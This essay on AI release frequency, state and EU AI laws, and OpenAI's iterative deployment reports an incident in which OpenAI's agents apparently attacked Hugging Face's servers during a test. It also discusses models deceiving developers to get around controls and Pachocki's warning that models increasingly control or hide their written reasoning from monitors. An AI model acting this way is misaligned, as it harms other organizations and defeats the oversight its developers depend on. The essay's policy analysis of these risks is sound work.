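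The disagreement matters most for release policy. If most harm comes from widespread use, frequent releases are fairly safe, because organizations adopt only some of them and can learn from early mistakes. If a few fast users can cause severe harm, the time to prepare ends when the model becomes public, or when somebody inside the company loses control of it. In that case, limited access can help, but only if the defenders who receive it are ready to use it.

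### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act shows how many models can come out while a state makes one law. It will require frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. The table counts only models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

| Stage | Date | Days since passage | Main general-purpose models released since passage | Each company's largest models only |
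|---|---|---|---|---|
| The legislature passes the bill | June 12, 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Governor Kathy Hochul signs it | December 19, 2025 | 190 | 7 | 6 |
| Most recent count | December 5, 2026 | 541 | 34 | 21 |
| The law takes effect | January 1, 2027 | 568 | at least 34 | at least 21 |

S&P Global's *Generative AI Digest* (2026) noted that New York's legislature sent Governor Hochul the RAISE Act amid the releases of Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. At about the same time, President Trump issued an executive order aimed at curbing state AI laws. The state used part of the 190 days between the bill's passage and its signing to negotiate changes that brought it closer to California's law. Companies then got another 378 days to prepare before it took effect.

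The risks changed a great deal in that time. OpenAI went from o3, which had failed Pattern Labs' hardest hacking challenges, to a model that OpenAI itself rated Critical for cybersecurity. But the delay did not make the law obsolete, because the law covers companies and models by size, not by name. Large developers had also had similar duties in California since January 2026, so New Yorkers were already getting some of the benefit.

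### California and the European Union

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, moved much faster. The legislature passed it on September 13, 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, 110 days after passage. Between the signing and the law taking effect, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released four of their largest models. Anthropic also released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the day Newsom signed.

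Most of the work came before those 110 days. California legislators proposed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, and Newsom vetoed it exactly a year before he signed SB 53. Counting from that first proposal, California took almost two years to pass a law. By then legislators had heard most of the objections and had a narrower text that the governor would accept.

The EU postponed parts of its AI Act six days before the first of them was due to apply. The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and its duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit decisions and school admissions, were due to apply on August 2, 2026. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, moved that date to December 2, 2027, and moved the date for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2, 2027, to August 2, 2028. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, according to The National Law Review's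 *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The European Commission had proposed the delay mainly because the technical standards that companies could use to show compliance weren't ready. Without them, a hospital or a bank might have spent heavily on measures that didn't meet the final standards. But organizations will keep using AI for these decisions without those duties for another 16 months. At the past year's rate, the three US developers would release about 19 more of their largest models in that time. The EU did not delay its separate rules for developers of general-purpose models.

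South Korea, Japan and Italy passed national AI laws in 2025, while the US government moved toward deregulation. Co-chairs Yolanda Gil and Raymond Perrault concluded in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report* that AI was growing faster than the systems around it could adapt.

### Reporting deadlines and release intervals

New York will give companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. California gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Both ordinary deadlines are shorter than the 58 days OpenAI takes on average between main models. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together have recently released at least one of their largest models about every 25 days. If those releases fell at random, the chance of one before a report was due would be about 11% with a 72-hour deadline and about 45% with a 15-day one.

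The date a company has to start counting from can matter even more. The July intrusion at Hugging Face has three possible start dates, though New York's law was not in force at the time. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on July 9.

| If OpenAI had started counting from | Report due after 72 hours | Report due after 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| June 27, when a security tool raised an alert | June 30 | July 12 |
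| July 5, when it opened a security incident | July 8 | July 20 |
| July 20, when it connected its agents to the attack | July 23 | August 4 |

A 72-hour deadline counted from either of the earlier dates would have gotten a report to the state before GPT-5.6 came out, while a 15-day deadline would not have, whichever date it was counted from. In practice, a company can start counting only when it recognizes an incident, and OpenAI did not understand the one in June. A shorter deadline speeds up reporting only after the company has recognized the problem.

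The intrusion might not have counted as a critical safety incident anyway. Under California's law, losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Legislators wrote these definitions in 2025, before AI agents broke into another company's servers during a test, so companies and officials may disagree about how to apply them.

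Even when companies report incidents to officials promptly, the public may not learn of them quickly. California's Office of Emergency Services receives the reports and, starting in 2027, will publish an anonymized summary once a year. The reports also don't have to explain what caused an incident. OpenAI discovered its role in the Hugging Face incident and disclosed it one day later, well within either deadline, but took another 36 days to publish its full analysis.

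The White House accord of September 29, 2026, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies, has a faster timetable than any of these laws. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). That is 93 days after signing, about one and a half times OpenAI's recent interval between main models. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the first auditors may start work before they know the standards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released five more main models in the 67 days after the signing.

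None of these rules sets a minimum time between finishing a model and releasing it, or between one release and the next. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report on a new frontier model no later than its release. The EU's duties for high-risk uses cover what organizations do with AI, not when developers release it. The voluntary European code of practice comes closest, with its example of 20 business days for testing, but a company can test one model while it sells another. The RAISE bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state could then have challenged a release without setting a waiting period, but changes agreed with the governor removed this ban.

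## Whether frequent releases are still iterative deployment

Lawmakers have let companies decide how long to wait between releases, so how much a company learns from one model before it releases the next depends mostly on its own practice. OpenAI still calls its practice iterative deployment, which Altman (2026) described in *Our principles* as "one of the most important things we've figured out". By then OpenAI was releasing a main model every month or two, and the term could mean several things.

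### Three meanings of "iterative"

OpenAI has used the idea in three senses:

- Small steps. The company releases models often, so each is only slightly more capable than the one before. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that steady growth lets the world "experience incrementally better capabilities".
- Learning. What people discover about one model changes the next. In 2023 OpenAI called this "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration".
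- Conditional access. The company lets more people use a model, or lets them use it more freely, only when its findings justify that. Altman promised in April 2026 to be cautious when uncertain and to keep "relaxing constraints with more evidence".

A company can set conditions on access to a model, or release models often, without learning from public use in time to change them. OpenAI made access to GPT-2 conditional in 2019, but what it learned could not change a model it had already trained. It released GPT-6.1 Sol seven days after GPT-6 Sol, too soon for public use of GPT-6 Sol to have taught it much about GPT-6.1 Sol.

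If capability grows steadily, halving the interval between releases halves the size of each step. Learning from each release becomes harder, but a lesson that comes too late for the next model can still improve the one after it. Conditional access becomes the hardest to maintain, because a finding has to arrive before the decision that depends on it. The AI Security Institute published its findings on GPT-6 Astra 90 days after the release, so anyone who learned of them then could use them to improve a later model, but not to argue against releasing Astra.

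In explaining iterative deployment, Altman wrote that "society needs to contend with each successive level of AI capability", understand it and integrate it, and that this "requires time". How long people have with each level depends on how fast capability rises, however many releases a company makes.

### The case for releasing often

A company that releases models infrequently still improves them between releases, but only its staff see the improvements. With a release every 180 days, the public's best model is on average 90 days behind the company's, on top of any time the company spends on testing. With a release every 58 days, the average is 29 days. Ordinary users face the same average delays before they can encounter a fault introduced at a random time during development.

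OpenAI also has political and security reasons for not holding models back. Altman warned in August 2026 against a few companies or people controlling AI, and said "society and the model will evolve together", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in too few hands* (2026). In its cybersecurity plan, OpenAI argued that advanced hacking ability would probably not stay with a few American laboratories for long, so defenders should get broad access to the best tools. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) expressed confidence that society "finds ways to co-evolve with the technology".

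Frequent releases make it easier to withdraw a model. When OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update in April 2025, it could return to a version about a month old. If the previous version had been a year old, users would have lost a year of improvements, and OpenAI would have had more reason to keep the faulty model. Even so, it kept some of the flattery to avoid losing a month of improvements.

Robert Trager, METR and others outside OpenAI accept parts of this case. Amodei wants AI development to slow down, but he called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. His argument supports having strong models to study, but researchers can study a model before the public has it.

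*Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control* (2026) mathematically models a company that trains a series of models and decides in advance when to deploy each one. Updating slowly leaves people with an outdated model, but updating quickly risks deploying a model worse than the one it replaces, which the paper counts as a safety violation. The waiting time grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the risk the company accepts, so a modest delay can make updates much safer. For example, if reducing the risk from 10% to 1% requires ten more days of waiting, reducing it from 1% to 0.1% requires only another ten. A fixed interval between updates does worse than a flexible schedule, especially when the speed of improvement varies.

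This result covers only some of the danger. It holds only if the company can estimate from past training how much its models improve and vary, and safety here means not getting worse. By that definition, a model that had become much better at breaking into computers could count as an improvement.

### The case against releasing often

OpenAI's 2025 argument for iterative deployment relied on progress being continuous. *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, part of a series of personal essays from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of superintelligence, points out that continuous progress need not be slow. In the same 2025 statement, OpenAI predicted that the world after AGI would probably differ more from today's than today's does from that of the 1500s, and that the transformation would start within a few years.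 A change that fast would not be safe just because it was predictable.

Capability grows with time, so dividing a year's progress into more releases makes each step smaller but doesn't give anyone more time to understand the total. The gap between a new model and the last one people have finished analyzing matters more than the gap between consecutive releases.

Suppose capability rises by 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the recent trend for reasoning models, and people need L days after each release to analyze the model. If a company releases a model every I days, the last fully analyzed model on any release day is I × ⌈L/I⌉ days old, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The table shows the gap in points between that model and the new one for two values of L.

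| Days between releases | Step from the previous model | Step from the last analyzed model, if analysis takes 120 days | The same, if analysis takes 50 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 50 | 1.9 | 5.8 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 4.6 | 1.9 |

If analyzing a model takes 120 days, going from a release every 180 days to one every 10 days makes the step from one model to the next 94% smaller but reduces the distance from the last analyzed model by only a third. If analysis takes 50 days, shortening the interval from 180 to 50 days reduces that distance a great deal, but shortening it further doesn't help. More frequent releases reduce what people don't yet understand only if each model can be analyzed before the next is released. Once releases come faster than that, only faster analysis or slower growth in capability can help.

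Anthropic is moving more than 100 staff to safety work, and Amodei called its six-week pre-training delay "very substantial", according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). The delay is about a third as long as a 120-day analysis.

Twelve small releases in a year also give a slow legislature no more time to adapt than two large ones would. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello.

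Models released close together also share tests and testers. Suppose five successive models have the same hidden fault, and a set of tests has an 80% chance of catching it. If testers wrote a new, independent set for each model, the fault would have about a 0.03% chance of getting past all five. If they used the same set each time, it would have a 20% chance. Five releases that all passed the same tests are much weaker evidence of safety than they appear.

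Later models can learn the wrong things from earlier ones. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) examines what happens when successful output from a deployed model becomes training data for its successors. Selecting successful output acts as a reward that nobody designed with safety in mind, and it could push the next model against its safety training. More generations in a year would mean more rounds of this selection.

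The public can't learn from models it never sees. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2026 that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable, and the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never meant for release. Anthropic's new 14-day waiting period addresses internal use directly. Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Amodei admitted this was much shorter than the 60 days he had previously called for. OpenAI took 55 days from the first warning signs in late May to realize that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. If other serious misbehavior can go unrecognized for that long, 60 days would be barely enough and 14 days far too short.

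### Pachocki's essay

On September 6, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its chief scientist explained in *An Alien Mind* why he thought AI development had to slow down (Pachocki, 2026). He described AI as "grown more than designed". Large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them. Nobody has a good theory of when a model will apply the values it learned in training to new situations, so developers have to watch what it does. Pachocki thought this checking was arguably even more important than the methods for aligning models.

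OpenAI's main way of checking has been to read the reasoning that models write down as they work. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish that reasoning in training, and it even hid the reasoning of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, from users, mainly to avoid pressure to make it look acceptable. Pachocki gave three reasons why this method is becoming less reliable:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages.
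- They are getting better at controlling their own reasoning.
- They can solve harder problems without writing any reasoning down.

He therefore expected "general AI progress to increasingly be bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring". He wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". This could slow the learning cycle in iterative deployment. A developer that can't rely on its monitoring takes longer to notice a problem, so L rises and the developer learns less between releases, even if the release interval stays the same.

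But Pachocki also saw a reason to keep training much smarter models quickly. He thought the best argument for doing so was the need for defenses against other people's AI. Defenders would need such models to secure infrastructure, stop hostile agents as they act and invent new kinds of protection. Kahn called this reasoning circular, since the answer to the dangers of powerful AI would be more powerful AI.

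The conflict is smaller if everyone slows down, because defenders need models better than the attackers' models, but not necessarily the best anyone could build. The need for defense is therefore a good argument against one company slowing down alone, but a poor one against everyone slowing down together. Suppose attackers are four months behind. If everyone develops at half speed, attackers need eight months to reach the defenders' current level, which gives defenders twice as long to use their tools. If only the leading company slows to half speed, attackers still reach today's level in four months and catch up with the leader after eight.

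The case for faster releases also depends on what defenders lack. In Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview found flaws faster than people could fix them, so a smarter model would not have removed the main obstacle. Stopping a hostile agent in real time may require a model about as capable as the attacker. But such a model would need access to important systems, and could become a danger itself if its operators couldn't monitor it. Defensive models must therefore also be limited to what operators are confident they can monitor, which weakens that case.

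Pachocki preferred to work faster on alignment and slow down together. He wanted auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce shared safety standards, and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until those standards existed. He also said that OpenAI was directing its research toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. The reason was again the race incentive, since he saw no other way to stay at the frontier. He did not claim that this was the right choice for the field as a whole.

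In *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, Mowshowitz agreed with most of the essay but observed that OpenAI and the other leading companies still planned by default to move quickly toward recursive self-improvement. He quoted a warning from Micah Carroll, who works on preparing for recursive self-improvement at OpenAI, that the industry can't rely on every company to slow down voluntarily when necessary. Without shared standards, Carroll wrote, "we're just waiting on other incidents". Mowshowitz also quoted Michael Chen's prediction that "all three pillars of a safety case" were about to fall. Chen expected agents to be highly capable, hard to monitor and of doubtful alignment, so developers would no longer be able to argue that a model was too weak to do serious harm, that monitors would catch it or that it had good intentions.

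A week after the essay, Altman said the new focus on safety would have downsides but be worth it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). OpenAI paused training that autumn, as Pachocki had hoped companies would, but it kept releasing models, so outsiders had no more time than before to study each one.

On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". It also proposed that developers show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. This would extend conditional access from releases to development. Downes (2026) read the proposal as an elaborate way of saying there are no limits. Altman had explained that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grew,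 so Downes has a point if each developer decides for itself how confident to be. The limits would mean more if the outside auditors Pachocki wanted made that judgment.

### Four questions for judging a release

Dates can show whether a release was frequent, but not whether it was iterative in the other two senses. Answering four questions about the release would come closer to showing that.

| Question | Good evidence of a yes | Evidence that does not settle it |
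|---|---|---|
| Did an earlier lesson change it? | A dated problem in an earlier model, a specific change made in response, and both models' scores on the same test | A general statement that the company learned from its users |
| Was access conditional on findings? | A condition written before the tests, results that arrived before the decision, and a record of what the company would have done if they had been worse | Tests that ended before the release but could not have stopped it |
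| Can the company withdraw it? | An earlier version still in working order, a rehearsed way of switching back, and an estimate of who would lose something they depend on | A promise to respond quickly |
| Was the step small compared with what people had understood? | A finished analysis of a recent model, and only a small gain over that model on tests of dangerous skills | A small change in the version number or in a general index |

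Some releases don't need good answers to all four questions. For a cheaper model that adds no new ability, it may be enough that the company can withdraw it. If a model could help someone do irreversible damage, withdrawing it afterward is too late, so the answers about conditions and step size matter most.

OpenAI gave unusually good evidence on the first question when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on the same tempting targets and published both results. But a yes to that question shows only that the company learned something, and the lesson may not be a good one. OpenAI also changed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in response to people who missed GPT-4o's warmth, a lesson of doubtful value for users at risk of becoming dependent.

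OpenAI has written conditions for models rated High, but a company can rewrite its conditions. *Silent Revision* (2026) compares successive versions of developers' safety frameworks to find undisclosed changes. In one framework, the developer first wrote "we will not release the frontier AI externally" if tests showed a high risk, but later allowed deployment once mitigations had reduced the risk to moderate or lower. The later rule still depends on findings, but it replaces a refusal with a judgment about whether the mitigations are good enough. A company that has never refused a release may have fixed every problem in time or set conditions that are easy to meet. Outsiders could tell which if the company published its safety group's recommendations, including any its leaders rejected.

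Companies can usually withdraw a model that runs on their own servers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Customers can make this harder, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, and attackers keep any exploits they have already written even after a model is withdrawn. Withdrawing a model therefore protects people best against harms that become visible before they become severe.

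GPT-6 Astra shows why the last question needs tests of particular skills. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI had published its analysis of GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the Hugging Face attack, so the most recent model it had studied in depth was only one main release behind Astra. But Astra was far better than Sol at hacking, the ability that mattered most, and OpenAI responded with conditional access.
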